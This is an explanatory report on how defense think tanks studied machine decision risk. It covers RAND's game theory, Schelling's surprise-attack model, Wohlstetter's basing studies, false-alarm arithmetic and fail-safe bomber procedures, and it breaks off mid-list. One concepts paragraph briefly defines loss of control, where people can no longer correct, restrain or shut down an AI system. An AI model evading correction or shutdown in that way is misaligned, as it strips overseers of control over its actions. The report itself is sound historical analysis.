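# Defense Think Tanks and the Risks of Machine Decisions, from the Cold War to Advanced AI

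## The institutions and the basic concepts

A defense think tank is a research organization that studies military questions for ministers, officers, legislators and their staffs. Most are private nonprofits, though governments pay for much of the work. Since the late 1940s, researchers at some think tanks have studied machine decision risk, the chance of serious harm because a machine warned, advised, chose or acted wrongly, or because people relied on it wrongly. The early studies concerned radar networks, bombers and missiles. Many recent ones concern artificial intelligence (AI), though researchers still use much of the older vocabulary.

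### Who does the research and who pays

American law has a category for the closest of these relationships, the federally funded research and development center. A private contractor runs the center and a government agency sponsors it, usually for decades. Gallo (2026), in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, a background paper for the US Congress, counts 41 of them, ten sponsored by the Defense Department. The center gets access to sensitive and proprietary data that ordinary contractors do not, under a contract of up to five years that the sponsor can renew repeatedly. In return, it must work objectively, avoid conflicts of interest, disclose its activities to the sponsor and refrain from using its access to compete with private firms. Because a contractor employs the staff, many federal limits on pay and hiring do not apply, which was one of the original attractions.

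Most of the centers' money has nothing to do with strategy papers. The 41 centers spent $31.8 billion on research and development in fiscal 2025, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025*. The federal government supplied 98.4% of that, including $7.1 billion from the Defense Department. Twelve big laboratories and engineering centers spent $25.5 billion of the total. This report concerns centers in a much smaller class, the "study and analysis" centers, which produce advice.

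RAND is the oldest of these. The US Army Air Forces, the forerunner of the Air Force, wanted to keep the civilian scientists who had helped in the Second World War, so it set up Project RAND under a contract with the Douglas Aircraft Company. *RAND Corporation*, a short history from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, dates the project to December 1945 and RAND's incorporation as a separate nonprofit to May 14, 1948. RAND's *Our History* dates the start to 1946, the year of the project's first report, a design study for a satellite. RAND's analysts later developed systems analysis, the method of comparing whole military systems by cost and effect against an opponent who responds.

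RAND has since expanded into health, housing and other fields, but the federal government remains its main customer. It now operates four federally funded centers, one each for the Air Force, the Army, the Office of the Secretary of War (currently a secondary title for the Secretary of Defense) and the Department of Homeland Security. According to RAND's *Consolidated Financial Statements*, federal agencies provided 92% of its US contract and grant revenue in fiscal 2025, up from 89% the year before. Contributions nearly tripled over the same period, from $32.7 million to $96.7 million.

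MITRE, another nonprofit, began in 1958 with Air Force sponsorship. Its first job, according to MITRE's *Our Story*, was to engineer the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), a computerized air defense network. In April 1955 a section of RAND had started helping the Massachusetts Institute of Technology program SAGE. MITRE records that this section split off in November 1956 as the System Development Corporation, with a $20 million contract to continue the work. In the 1950s, then, the Air Force was the customer for both the warning computers and the analysis of whether its bombers would survive a surprise attack, and it had a stake in the results of both.

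Herman Kahn, a physicist who wrote about nuclear war at RAND when the Air Force was its main funder, founded the Hudson Institute in 1961 with Max Singer and Oscar Ruebhausen. The institute's *History & Values* reports that Hudson turned to domestic, social and economic questions as money for military research fell.

Other institutions stand further from the armed services. The Brookings Institution goes back to 1916, when a group of government reformers founded the Institute for Government Research. Brookings' *Our History* records the 1927 merger that produced the present organization. Brookings is relevant here for its studies of nuclear command in the 1980s and 1990s. David Abshire and Admiral Arleigh Burke founded the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) at Georgetown University in 1962, and it has been independent since 1987. The Stockholm International Peace Research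 Institute (SIPRI) dates from 1966 and was established by a decision of the Swedish Parliament. It works from open sources and still gets a substantial part of its budget from an annual Swedish government grant.

Two Washington institutions are much younger. Kurt Campbell and Michèle Flournoy, both former Pentagon officials, founded the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in 2007, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opened in early 2019 to study new technologies and their effect on security, with a $55 million launch grant from the charitable funder Open Philanthropy.

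### Four roles for a machine

A machine can warn, advise, choose or execute in a military decision. Each role goes wrong in a different way, and a safeguard for one may not help with another.

A warning machine reports what is happening. The standard early example is SAGE, whose computers combined the returns from many radars into a single picture of the aircraft approaching North America, which officers then interpreted. Any warning system can report an attack that is not happening, called a false alarm, or fail to report a real one, called a missed attack. For a given set of sensors, lowering the threshold at which a signal counts as an attack reduces missed attacks but increases false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Only better information, such as a second sensor that works on a different principle, can reduce both.

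An advising machine recommends an action and leaves the decision to a person. A civilian example is TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on commercial aircraft, whose operating logic MITRE developed in 1981. TCAS tracks nearby planes and, if two are on course to collide, issues an instruction to climb or descend, which the pilot carries out. Part of the risk comes from automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough checking. This bias grows more dangerous as the machine becomes more reliable, because the person checking it gets less practice at catching errors.

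A choosing machine picks one option from several, and its pick stands unless someone intervenes. One example is a chess program that RAND researchers wrote in the organization's early years, which selected a move for a given position. A chess move has few consequences, but a machine that chooses targets works the same way. Someone defines what counts as a good outcome, and the machine searches for the option that scores best. If the score omits something the designers care about, the machine will choose without taking it into account.

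An executing machine carries out a choice that somebody has already made. The guidance computer in a ballistic missile steers toward coordinates that officers loaded before launch. It cannot choose the target. The dangers are a wrong coordinate, a mechanical fault or an order that nobody can take back.

Real equipment often combines these roles. SAGE also helped to direct interceptor aircraft toward their targets, and a naval mine senses a ship, treats it as a target and explodes with nobody present. A machine's role also depends on how much time people have to consider its output. A machine is an adviser if an officer has an hour to weigh its recommendation, but with only ten seconds to decide, the officer has in practice left the machine as the chooser, whatever the manual calls it. Military policy often refers to a human in the loop, who must approve each action, or a human on the loop,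 who only supervises and can intervene. Neither phrase specifies whether the person has the time and information to disagree with the machine.

### Deterrence, utility and equilibrium

Cold War analysts studied these machines mainly for their effect on deterrence. To deter an adversary is to persuade it not to attack because it would lose more than it gained. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation, so it requires forces that can survive a first attack and strike back, which is called second-strike capability. RAND considers its work on helping Air Force bombers survive a surprise Soviet attack a key part of Cold War deterrence.

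The arguments usually rest on the rational-actor model, which treats a state or other decision-maker as one agent with consistent preferences that picks the option with the highest expected utility. Analysts assign each possible outcome a number, called its utility. To calculate an option's expected utility, they multiply the probability of each of its possible outcomes by that outcome's utility and add the results.

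Suppose two hostile states are in a crisis and each can either hold its fire or strike first. Suppose also that their forces are vulnerable, so that whoever strikes first destroys most of the other side's weapons. One side's utilities might look like this, with the other side's the mirror image (the numbers are invented):

| | Other side holds | Other side strikes |
|---|---|---|
| This side holds | 0 | −100 |
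| This side strikes | −20 | −80 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing only their own. The prisoner's dilemma, the most famous game to come out of RAND, has one, while this game has two. The first is peace, in which both sides hold, because a side that switched to striking would lower its payoff from 0 to −20. The second is a war that neither side wants, in which both strike, because a side that switched to holding would lower its payoff from −80 to −100.

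Which one the two sides end up in depends on what each expects the other to do. Let q be one side's estimate of the probability that the other is striking. Holding has an expected utility of −100q, and striking has an expected utility of −80q − 20(1 − q), or −20 − 60q. The two are equal at q = 0.5. On an ordinary day, with q at 0.01, holding is worth −1 and striking −20.6. If a warning computer then reports incoming missiles and q rises to 0.6, holding is worth −60 and striking −56. A government that follows the model fires its missiles, and if the report was a false alarm, it has started the war. Firing because sensors report an attack, before any weapon has landed, is called launch on warning.

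Second-strike capability changes the payoffs. Suppose each side's forces can survive a first strike and retaliate in full. Striking is then worth −80 whatever the other side does, and holding is worth −80q, so holding is better whenever q is less than 1. A government that receives the same false alarm that started a war in the first case now has a reason to wait and check. Analysts call this condition crisis stability, meaning that neither side gains by striking first during a crisis. RAND described it more plainly as avoiding actions that could alarm the other side into considering nuclear weapons. The calculation also explains why people who worried about faulty computers spent so much effort on bomber bases and missile silos, since better-protected forces make a warning error less dangerous even though they don't make it less likely.

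The main weakness of this analysis is that it assumes a single agent with one value of q. Governments consist of many people who know different things, and command and control, meaning the people, procedures and equipment through which warnings reach leaders and orders reach forces, can fail in places the table leaves out. The two sides also cannot see each other's intentions. Escalation is any increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict. It is inadvertent when it results from an act whose effect on the other side was not intended, as when one government disperses its bombers for safety and the other thinks it is preparing to attack. A machine can contribute to inadvertent escalation without malfunctioning.

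Alignment is making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. The chess program's score, which omits something people care about, is a small example of misalignment. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI able to replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Definitions of AGI vary, which is partly why forecasts of its arrival vary too. Because such a system could fill all four roles at once, recent authors add a further danger, loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system.

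### Framing, and the limits of the record

Analysts who agree on the facts of an incident can still frame it differently. In this report, framing means which failure an analyst treats as the problem, whom the analyst treats as the decider, and which remedy follows. Suppose a computer reports missiles when there are none. An engineer may see a sensor fault, treat the machine as in effect the decider, and ask for a second radar. A strategist may see vulnerable forces, treat the head of government as the decider, and ask for hardened silos so that the leader is under less pressure to act at once. Both remedies could be sensible, but silos do not repair the computer, and neither remedy helps a duty officer who has not been trained to doubt the screen.

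Sponsors have some influence on how research is framed, mostly through the questions they ask. RAND says that requests from clients and grantmakers largely drive its research topics. It also describes its work as free from political or commercial pressure. Both can be true, because analysts can honestly answer a question that somebody else picked. An air force is more likely to ask how its bombers can survive than whether it needs them. RAND argues for philanthropic funding on the grounds that some questions are "too big, too complex, or too new" for its clients.

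Outside checks on the Defense Department's five study and analysis centers are limited. Gallo reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, reviewed the centers in 2019 and found that their conflict-of-interest policies followed the rules. That finding is reassuring about analysts who might own shares in a missile company, but it has little bearing on which studies the department commissions. In 2022 the GAO found that the Pentagon office responsible for the whole program did not have yearly access to information on the centers' performance.

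Some findings are also missing from the public record because the privileged access that makes a center useful to its sponsor requires secrecy. According to RAND's *About NSRD*, the sponsors of RAND's defense institute include the defense intelligence community. Agencies released some Cold War studies only decades later. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how representative the published reports are.

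Most of the open literature is American, and its largest gap is the lack of work from other countries. SIPRI and some British researchers partly fill this gap, but Soviet institutes published little in comparable detail during the Cold War, and much Chinese military research remains closed. For long stretches, the literature therefore describes Soviet and Chinese decision-makers only as American analysts imagined them, often as rational actors much like the analysts themselves.

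## Game theory at RAND and the rational opponent, 1948 to 1960

RAND's early analysts had to advise the Air Force on deterring Soviet leaders whose intentions they did not know. One tool they adopted was game theory, the mathematics of decisions in which each person's best choice depends on what others choose. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published its founding text, *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, in 1944. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher were among the academics RAND recruited after the war to think about strategy scientifically, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). In 1950 the two ran an experiment that cast doubt on how well the theory predicts what people do.

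### Turning preferences into numbers

To calculate an expected utility, an analyst needs a number for every outcome. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed how to get those numbers from a person's choices between gambles. For example, a government might prefer peace to a limited war and a limited war to a nuclear war. The analyst gives peace a utility of 100 and nuclear war a utility of 0, then asks the government to choose between a limited war for certain and a gamble with probability p of peace and 1 − p of nuclear war. The government will refuse the gamble when p is small and accept it when p is close to 1, so at some p in between it will be indifferent. If that p is 0.9, the limited war has the same utility as the gamble, which is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90.

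The method works only if preferences are consistent in four ways. The person must be able to compare any two options. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. There must always be a switching point like the 0.9 above. Mixing two options with the same third possibility, in the same proportions, must never reverse the preference between them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone who meets these conditions acts as if maximizing expected utility. The end points of 0 and 100 are arbitrary, because multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, does not change any choice. The numbers therefore cannot be used to tell whether one government wants peace more than another.

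In a game of pure conflict, where one side wins whatever the other loses, an analyst can ignore the opponent's intentions and pick the strategy with the least bad worst case. But both sides can lose a nuclear war, so the opponent's preferences matter. By assuming that those preferences were consistent, RAND analysts could represent them with a few numbers. They could put American estimates of Soviet utilities into a table, then change the estimates and see whether the recommended strategy changed.

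Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked at RAND in the late 1950s, openly acknowledged that assuming rational behavior was convenient. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he wrote that the assumption lets analysts "identify our own analytical processes with those of the hypothetical participants". He defended it as productive for building theory and did not claim it was the closest to the truth.

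Experimenters soon tested whether people have such consistent preferences. *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (Roth, 1993) describes a 1951 study in which Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee offered people gambles for real money, worked out a utility curve for each person, and used it to predict that person's choices among more complicated gambles. They judged the predictions "not so good as might be hoped, but their general direction is correct."

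In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais found a result that was harder to reconcile with expected-utility theory. He first asked people to choose between 100 million francs for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing. He then offered them a choice between an 11% chance of 100 million and a 10% chance of 500 million. Many took the certain money in the first case and the chance of 500 million in the second. No set of utilities fits both choices, because under the theory anyone who prefers the certain money should also prefer the 11% chance of 100 million. Allais's sums were hypothetical, but later experimenters found the same pattern with small amounts of real money. A leader who puts extra weight on certainty, as these people did, would not behave as an expected-utility table predicts.

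### One hundred rounds of the prisoner's dilemma

Flood and Dresher wanted to know whether people who play a game repeatedly would learn to reach its Nash equilibrium. In January 1950 they had two colleagues, the economist Armen Alchian and the mathematician John Williams, play one game 100 times. The players communicated only by their moves. The payoffs were in cents, with Alchian's first in each cell:

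| | Williams cooperates | Williams defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alchian cooperates | ½, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Alchian defects | 1, −1 | 0, ½ |

Whatever Williams does, Alchian earns more by defecting. He gets 1 instead of ½ if Williams cooperates, and 0 instead of −1 if Williams defects. Williams also earns more by defecting in either case. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, though both players would earn more if both cooperated. The mathematician Albert Tucker later made up a story about two prisoners, each deciding whether to confess, to explain the game to psychologists at Stanford. Theorists have since applied the game to arms control, climate change and many other problems, and RAND researchers now use related games to model the race to AGI.

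If both men had defected every time, Alchian would have earned nothing and Williams 50 cents. If both had always cooperated, Alchian would have earned 50 cents and Williams a dollar. Roth reports that Alchian earned 40 cents and Williams 65. Stanford University's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment* records that Player 1 (Alchian) cooperated 68 times and Player 2 (Williams) 78 times. The earnings and counts imply that both cooperated in 60 rounds, both defected in 14, Williams cooperated alone in 18, and Alchian cooperated alone in eight. Williams cooperated more often but earned only 15 cents more than he would have at the equilibrium of mutual defection, while Alchian earned 40 cents more.

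This matches Alchian to Player 1. Part of the evidence is a second-hand story from the economist Barkley Rosser, reprinted by Econlib (2013), in which the mathematician offers cooperation first and Alchian is slow to return it.

Both players kept a log of comments. Player 1 at first expected both to defect, while Player 2 saw the value of cooperating and began to do so early. After about ten rounds both were cooperating. Player 1 still defected from time to time, annoyed that the other man was earning more, and Player 2 punished him on the next move. Player 2 wrote "The stinker" after one defection. Elsewhere he called his opponent "a shady character" and complained, "He can't stand success." They cooperated without a break from round 83 to round 98. Player 1 defected in round 99, and both defected in round 100.

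Flood and Dresher took this as evidence against the idea that people tend to choose equilibrium strategies. In *Some Experimental Games*, Flood (1958) suggested adding a "split-the-difference principle" to the theory. The principle would also set the price in an ordinary bargain, such as the sale of a used car.

John Nash, whose equilibrium the experiment was testing, read a draft and objected that the two men had been playing "one large multimove game". A strategy in such a game is a complete plan that includes how to react to the other player's moves. Constant defection is still the only exact equilibrium of 100 rounds. Nobody can punish a defection in round 100, so both players should defect then. They therefore have nothing to lose by defecting in round 99, and so on back to round 1. Nash thought that 100 rounds were too many for people to reason this way, and he expected them to behave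 roughly as if the game had no fixed end.

An open-ended game has another equilibrium, in which each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever. Suppose every round has the same chance d of being followed by another. With the payoffs above, Alchian can expect 0.5/(1 − d) if he keeps cooperating, against 1 if he defects now and gets nothing afterward, so he should cooperate if d is at least one half. Williams gains more from a single defection and needs d to be at least two thirds. Nash also predicted "a little flurry of aggressiveness at the end", which describes rounds 99 and 100 well.

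Nash's reading explains more of the record than Flood and Dresher's. They printed his comments but did not change their minds. Nash proposed a better test, in which players would rotate among partners and not learn others' choices until the end. In 1954 he and three co-authors reported other experiments and, for the same reason, advised against keeping the same group of players together. Flood and Dresher's experiment was also very small, with only one pair of colleagues playing for pennies.

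Later experiments did not settle how much people cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. The game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa had conjectured that reasonable people would cooperate if the game were repeated. By 1960 some experimenters had found little cooperation and considered the conjecture unsupported. Lave's RAND paper *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (1960) presented techniques that produced more cooperation, and attributed the conflicting results mainly to differences in method between economists and psychologists. The experimental set-up apparently affected how people played the same kind of game, which was discouraging for anyone hoping to predict Soviet behavior from the payoffs alone.

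### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

The threat of punishment in the next round helped keep Alchian and Williams cooperating, but after a surprise nuclear attack there might be no next round. Schelling analyzed this problem in a RAND paper, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), which became a chapter of his book. In his example, an armed householder goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

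The game has these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Other side holds | Other side strikes |
|---|---|---|
| This side holds | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| This side strikes | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The table above doubles Schelling's payoffs of 1, 0.5, −0.5 and 0 and adds 1 to each, which doesn't change either side's choices. As in the earlier crisis example, the only reason to strike is fear that the other side will. If q is again the estimated probability that the other side strikes, holding is worth 3(1 − q) and striking is worth 2 − q, so holding is better only when q is below one half.

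Whether a false alarm pushes q past that point depends on how likely the government already thought an attack was. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a warning system reports 95% of real attacks and has a 1% chance of a false alarm in any given period. On a quiet day, the government puts the probability of an attack at 0.1%. After an alarm, Bayes' rule raises this to only about 9%, because false alarms are far more common than attacks. Holding is worth 2.7 and striking 1.9, so the government waits. In a crisis, it might start from 2%. The same alarm then raises q to about 66%, and striking is worth more than holding, 1.3 to 1.0.

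Schelling wanted to know whether each side's fear of attack could increase the other's even without an alarm. He gave each side a fixed probability of attacking irrationally or by mistake, and assumed that both sides knew both probabilities. If each probability is 0.2, a decision by both sides to hold is worth about 2.3 to each, while choosing to strike is worth 1.8, so both hold and neither needs to worry about what the other fears. If each probability is 0.8, the payoffs become a prisoner's dilemma and both strike. In this model, the risk of a mistake is either too small to change anyone's decision or large enough to make war certain.

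This result contradicts the intuition behind the burglar story, in which fear builds gradually. Schelling reproduced that gradual buildup by adding a warning system. A government that becomes more worried about an attack will lower its threshold for treating a signal as real, which makes it more likely to attack because of a false alarm. The other side then has more to fear and lowers its own threshold. Schelling called such a system "the rational, mechanical counterpart of our nervousness in facing the burglar." This can happen even when both governments act rationally and their warning systems make errors only at the normal rate.

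The process resembles the multiplier in economics, the field Schelling had trained in. If each side's probability of attacking is 2% plus half of the other side's probability, both settle at 4%. If the fraction is nine tenths, they settle at 20%. At a fraction of 1 or more, there is no stable level and fear keeps growing. A more alert warning system can have the opposite effect, because an enemy that is harder to surprise is a less attractive target.

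Some of the conclusions were odd for a paper from an Air Force contractor. If the two sides' risks of deliberate attack were equal, and they could negotiate only over identical warning systems, both would do best to have none. A government could also gain by visibly reducing its own ability to launch a surprise attack, or by paying to improve its enemy's warning system. Schelling compared paying for the enemy's system to an arrangement between partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

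The weakest part of the model is the assumption that each side knows the other's probability of attacking by mistake. Schelling assumed this to avoid an endless series of guesses about guesses. Real governments keep their error rates and launch rules secret, so their rivals can only guess at q. The model therefore explains well how a warning machine can affect a decision to attack, but it cannot be used to determine how close any real pair of governments was to the threshold.

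### Commitment and the threat that leaves something to chance

A second-strike capability helps deter an enemy only if the enemy believes the victim will use it, or will fight over something less than its own survival. Nuclear threats are hard to believe because carrying one out would be ruinous for the side that made it.

Part of Schelling's answer was that people can gain power over others by removing their own choices. For example, if a seller knows that a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house, the buyer can bet a third person $5,000 that he won't pay more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him. If the seller knows about the bet and the buyer cannot cancel it, the seller's best choice is to accept $16,000. American troops in Europe had a similar purpose. They were a "trip wire" that would involve the United States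 in a European war whether or not it wanted to fight at that point.

A machine that responds automatically is a commitment of the same kind. Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine, a hypothetical device that would destroy the world if an enemy attacked, was the extreme case. The danger is that both sides may commit themselves. If the seller has already made a binding promise to take no less than $19,000, there is no sale. When messages are slow, each side can bind itself before learning that the other has done so.

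Many disputes are also too small for anyone to believe a threat of certain war. For these, Schelling described a threat that leaves something to chance, in which a government creates a risk of war that it does not fully control. If one of two people in a rowboat threatens to drown them both unless the other rows, the other will not believe it. Rocking the boat is more persuasive, because it might tip over whether or not anyone wants it to. Schelling's ideal version was a box that its owner could not stop once it was running. A roulette wheel inside would spin once a day, each time with a known chance of starting total war, until the enemy complied.

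The risk grows the longer the enemy holds out. A 1% chance of disaster each week comes to about 10% after ten weeks and 41% after a year. The owner of the box faces the same odds as the enemy, so the threat makes sense only if the enemy can comply quickly.

In a real crisis, the chance of inadvertent war comes from alerts, delegated authority, panic and false alarms. An engineer sees a warning system that might start a war by accident as a hazard to remove, but in Schelling's account it also helps make an aggressor cautious. Soviet leaders could expect American forces to become more sensitive to warnings whenever the Soviet Union caused a crisis. Schelling wrote that governments should generally keep the chance of inadvertent war to a minimum. But if some of the deterrence comes from that chance, reducing it also weakens deterrence, and a government that wants leverage has a reason to tolerate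 some risk.

Schelling also warned against taking comfort from a crisis that ended peacefully. If Soviet leaders estimated that a crisis carried a small risk of war, and no war followed, they would have little reason to think their estimate was wrong. The same caution applies to false alarms that did not lead to war.

### The criticism of Cold War rationality

Several historians and political theorists have objected to these models' idea of rationality. Amadae's *Prisoners of Reason* (2015) argues that the bleak result comes from the assumptions of game theory, not from the prisoners' situation. Amadae imagines different people in the prisoner's position. A commando stays silent out of honor, and a team member stays silent because that is best for both. Someone else would stay silent if assured that the partner would too, but confesses out of fear. Most game theorists accept only the reasoning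 of another character, *Homo strategicus*, who confesses because it pays whatever the partner does. Amadae writes that in a world of prisoner's dilemmas "every actor most prefers to sucker everyone else", and that students of the theory learn to regard promises and fair play as irrelevant.

Defenders of game theory usually reply that utilities can stand for any goals, including generous ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who rationally pursue unselfish aims can also end up worse off than if they had not. Amadae makes the better point that game theory attaches value to outcomes, while someone who keeps a promise may care about how an outcome comes about. This matters for arms control, where a government may keep an agreement because it gave its word. But the criticism fits the prisoner's dilemma better than the surprise-attack game. In the surprise-attack game,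 each side most prefers mutual restraint, and a prisoner who confesses only out of fear is in much the same position as Schelling's householder.

In *How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind* (2013), Paul Erickson and five co-authors argued more broadly that Cold War social scientists had narrowed reason to following formal rules, ideally ones a computer could apply, with little room for judgment. That ideal made it easier to imagine a machine making decisions in place of a person.

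This criticism fits Schelling poorly, because he spent much of his book on the limits of rationality. He warned that results based on assuming rationality might be "a caricature" of real behavior and proposed using them as a benchmark. He treated irrationality as several different faults, such as inconsistent values, bad calculation, lost messages and disagreement within a group that has to decide together. His examples included Hitler, the French Parliament and the radar operators at Pearl Harbor. He also pointed out that a crisis decision may depend on who happens to be in the room and whether someone has finished a particular study.

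However, his models represented several of these faults only as a single probability of error, which cannot show which officer would misread which screen. The formal theory may also have reached fewer policymakers than its critics suppose. In the preface to the 1980 edition, Schelling wrote that he had been wrong to hope that game theorists would turn to practical problems. He recalled that a journal editor had recently made him delete the two-by-two tables from an article on arms control to avoid intimidating readers.

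## Systems analysis, false alarms and accidental war, 1954 to 1962

Schelling's models implied that a false alarm is less dangerous when a country's weapons can survive a first strike, but they could not predict how many of the Air Force's weapons would survive. A RAND group led by Albert Wohlstetter, who had trained as a mathematical logician, estimated this base by base. The group concluded that very few weapons might survive, and that the number depended heavily on how early a warning came and how fast anyone acted on it.

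### From counting bombers to counting survivors

The work began in 1951, when the Air Force wanted to know where the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which flew its nuclear bombers, should put its overseas bases. As Zarate and Sokolski recount in *Nuclear Heuristics* (2009), the existing plan was to move the bombers in a crisis from about 30 bases in the United States to about 70 installations abroad.

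*Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954), known as R-266, compared possible basing systems by four distances: from each base to its targets, to good entry points into Soviet defenses, to its supplies, and to the places from which Soviet forces could attack it. It also estimated each system's cost and bomber losses, including losses on the ground. Wohlstetter generally resolved uncertainties in favor of the system he expected to do worse, so that if it still did worse, resolving them differently would not change the result.

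The existing plan relied on bases near the Soviet Union, which shortened the flight to the target but were easy to attack. Keeping the bombers at home and using simple overseas bases mainly for refueling was cheaper and safer. The Air Force had accepted this by late 1953, before the full report came out, but missiles were already threatening to make the solution obsolete. Wohlstetter and Hoffman warned in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* (1954) that the defenses planned for the 1950s would be useless against a missile that arrived with essentially no warning.

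The follow-up study, RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956), or R-290, examined the home bases. In one of its map exercises, 56 Soviet bombers attack 29 SAC bases, flying mostly alone and in darkness through gaps in the radar cover. The only usable warning comes from one unidentified aircraft, which appears at most 50 minutes before the first bomb, but SAC needs at least an hour to get its first bomber into the air. The raid damages or destroys 86% of the SAC bombers.

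RAND then calculated how much a faster response would help in a hypothetical 1961 attack by 300 bombers that avoided the distant radar line. If a third of SAC's force could take off within an hour, at most 15% of the whole force would survive ready for combat. If that third could take off within 15 minutes, almost all of the third would survive. Official war games had not revealed the problem because their designers assumed a generous warning time, even though a sensible attacker would try to shorten it.

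Adding more bombers would not help much, since one bomb could destroy all the aircraft at a base. Wohlstetter (1958) brought this argument to the public in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, an essay that also appeared in the journal *Foreign Affairs*. A journalist had written that ten American bombers with hydrogen bombs would deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that even if the ten bombers stood far apart in extremely strong shelters, the chance of one surviving would be about one in a million.

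He listed six hurdles for a retaliatory force. The force must operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive an attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the air defenses, and destroy targets that may be sheltered. Losses compound from one hurdle to the next. If 80% of the remaining force got over each of the five wartime hurdles (an invented figure), only about 33% would get over all five.

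These studies measured what a Soviet attack could do, and R-290 said plainly that it did not consider one imminent. In 1962 the British physicist P. M. S. Blackett objected that Wohlstetter, in describing circumstances in which starting a nuclear war would be sane, had not thought hard enough about what such a war would mean. Wohlstetter argued that deterrence depends on comparing risks, and that a government facing disaster may gamble. His favorite example was Japan. In November 1941, an American Army staff conference thought a Japanese attack improbable because the hazards were too great. Japanese planners had been debating whether the odds of success at Pearl Harbor were 60–40 or 40–60, and they went ahead. The example shows that leaders can take terrible risks, but not how likely Soviet leaders were to take them.

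The studies also reflect the interests of their sponsor, the Air Force, though not consistently. R-290 found the Air Force's own plans inadequate. But *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* (Wohlstetter and Rowen, 1959) rejected a theory popular in the other armed services, that a small retaliatory force would be enough, and predicted that the Air Force would keep the main role in nuclear war.

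### How much an alarm proves

If bombers can survive an attack only by taking off in time, a missed warning could cost a country most of its deterrent, so the country has a strong reason to accept more false alarms. RAND did not expect intelligence to solve this problem. It wrote in its report about signs of Soviet preparation, "We can state, unequivocally, that they will be equivocal." Such signs might mean an attack, a defensive measure or an exercise, and the Soviet Union could run exercises partly to hide preparations for a real attack.

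Roberta Wohlstetter, a RAND historian married to Albert, found the same problem in her 1962 study of Pearl Harbor. American officials had plenty of relevant intelligence, but it was buried in irrelevant material that supported other interpretations.

The arithmetic of rare events makes this worse. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000. A sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000. In 100,000 days, or about 274 years, one should expect one attack and about 100 false alarms. An alarm is therefore real only about 1% of the time:

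0.99 × 0.00001 ÷ (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.0098

If a second sensor has the same error rates and errs independently of the first, both will give a false alarm on only 1 day in a million, and an alarm from both will be real about 91% of the time. But requiring both to agree raises the share of missed attacks from 1% to about 2%.

Most of the gain disappears if the sensors share even a few faults. Two radars might feed the same computer, or react to the same meteor shower. The table shows what happens when some fraction of each sensor's false alarms comes from a cause that triggers both.

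| Evidence | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% |
| Two sensors, no shared faults | 91% |
| Two sensors, 1 false alarm in 100 shared | 47% |
| Two sensors, 1 false alarm in 10 shared | 9% |
| Two sensors, every false alarm shared | 1% |

A shared fault can lie outside the sensors, as in 1979 and 1980, when American false alarms began inside the command computers. In an earlier case, on November 24, 1961, during the Berlin crisis, an electronic system failed at the headquarters of the North American air defense command, according to a *New York Times* report reprinted in New Left Review. For four minutes it seemed that the United States might be under attack. SAC alerted its bases worldwide, and crews rushed bombers carrying hydrogen bombs onto the runways. SAC's commander said he had suspected a signal failure and had not alerted the president.

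A crisis also makes an alarm more convincing, as in the surprise-attack game. If officials already put the chance of attack that day at 1 in 100, an alarm from one sensor raises their estimate to 91%, the same as alarms from two sensors would on an ordinary day, even though nobody has checked the alarm.

R-290 proposed that SAC take less disruptive actions on weak evidence of an attack and save the most disruptive ones for strong evidence. At the time, SAC's response was tied to alerts designed for the whole country, which were so disruptive that officials could seldom declare them. RAND wanted SAC to respond earlier and in stages, using a statistical method that factories already used for quality control. Each new report multiplies the odds of an attack by the probability of that report during an attack, divided by its probability otherwise. (For the sensor above, this ratio is 990.) Each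 time the odds rise past another threshold, SAC makes a more serious response.

At a 1% chance of attack, a response is worth making only if the loss it would prevent is about 100 times the harm of responding by mistake. Sending crews to their aircraft could easily meet that standard, but firing missiles could not, because a mistaken launch would mean a world war. RAND accepted that SAC would often respond to false alarms and even saw an advantage in it, because the responses would give crews realistic practice.

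### Fail-safe and the problem of missiles

The most serious of these preliminary responses was to send the bombers toward their targets. Under the fail-safe procedure, later called positive control, this did not commit them to an attack:

1. Before takeoff, each crew learns the point on its route where it must turn back.
2. When a serious but uncertain warning arrives, the bombers take off, so that an attack on their bases cannot destroy them.
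3. While they fly, commanders check the warning and the government decides whether to go to war.
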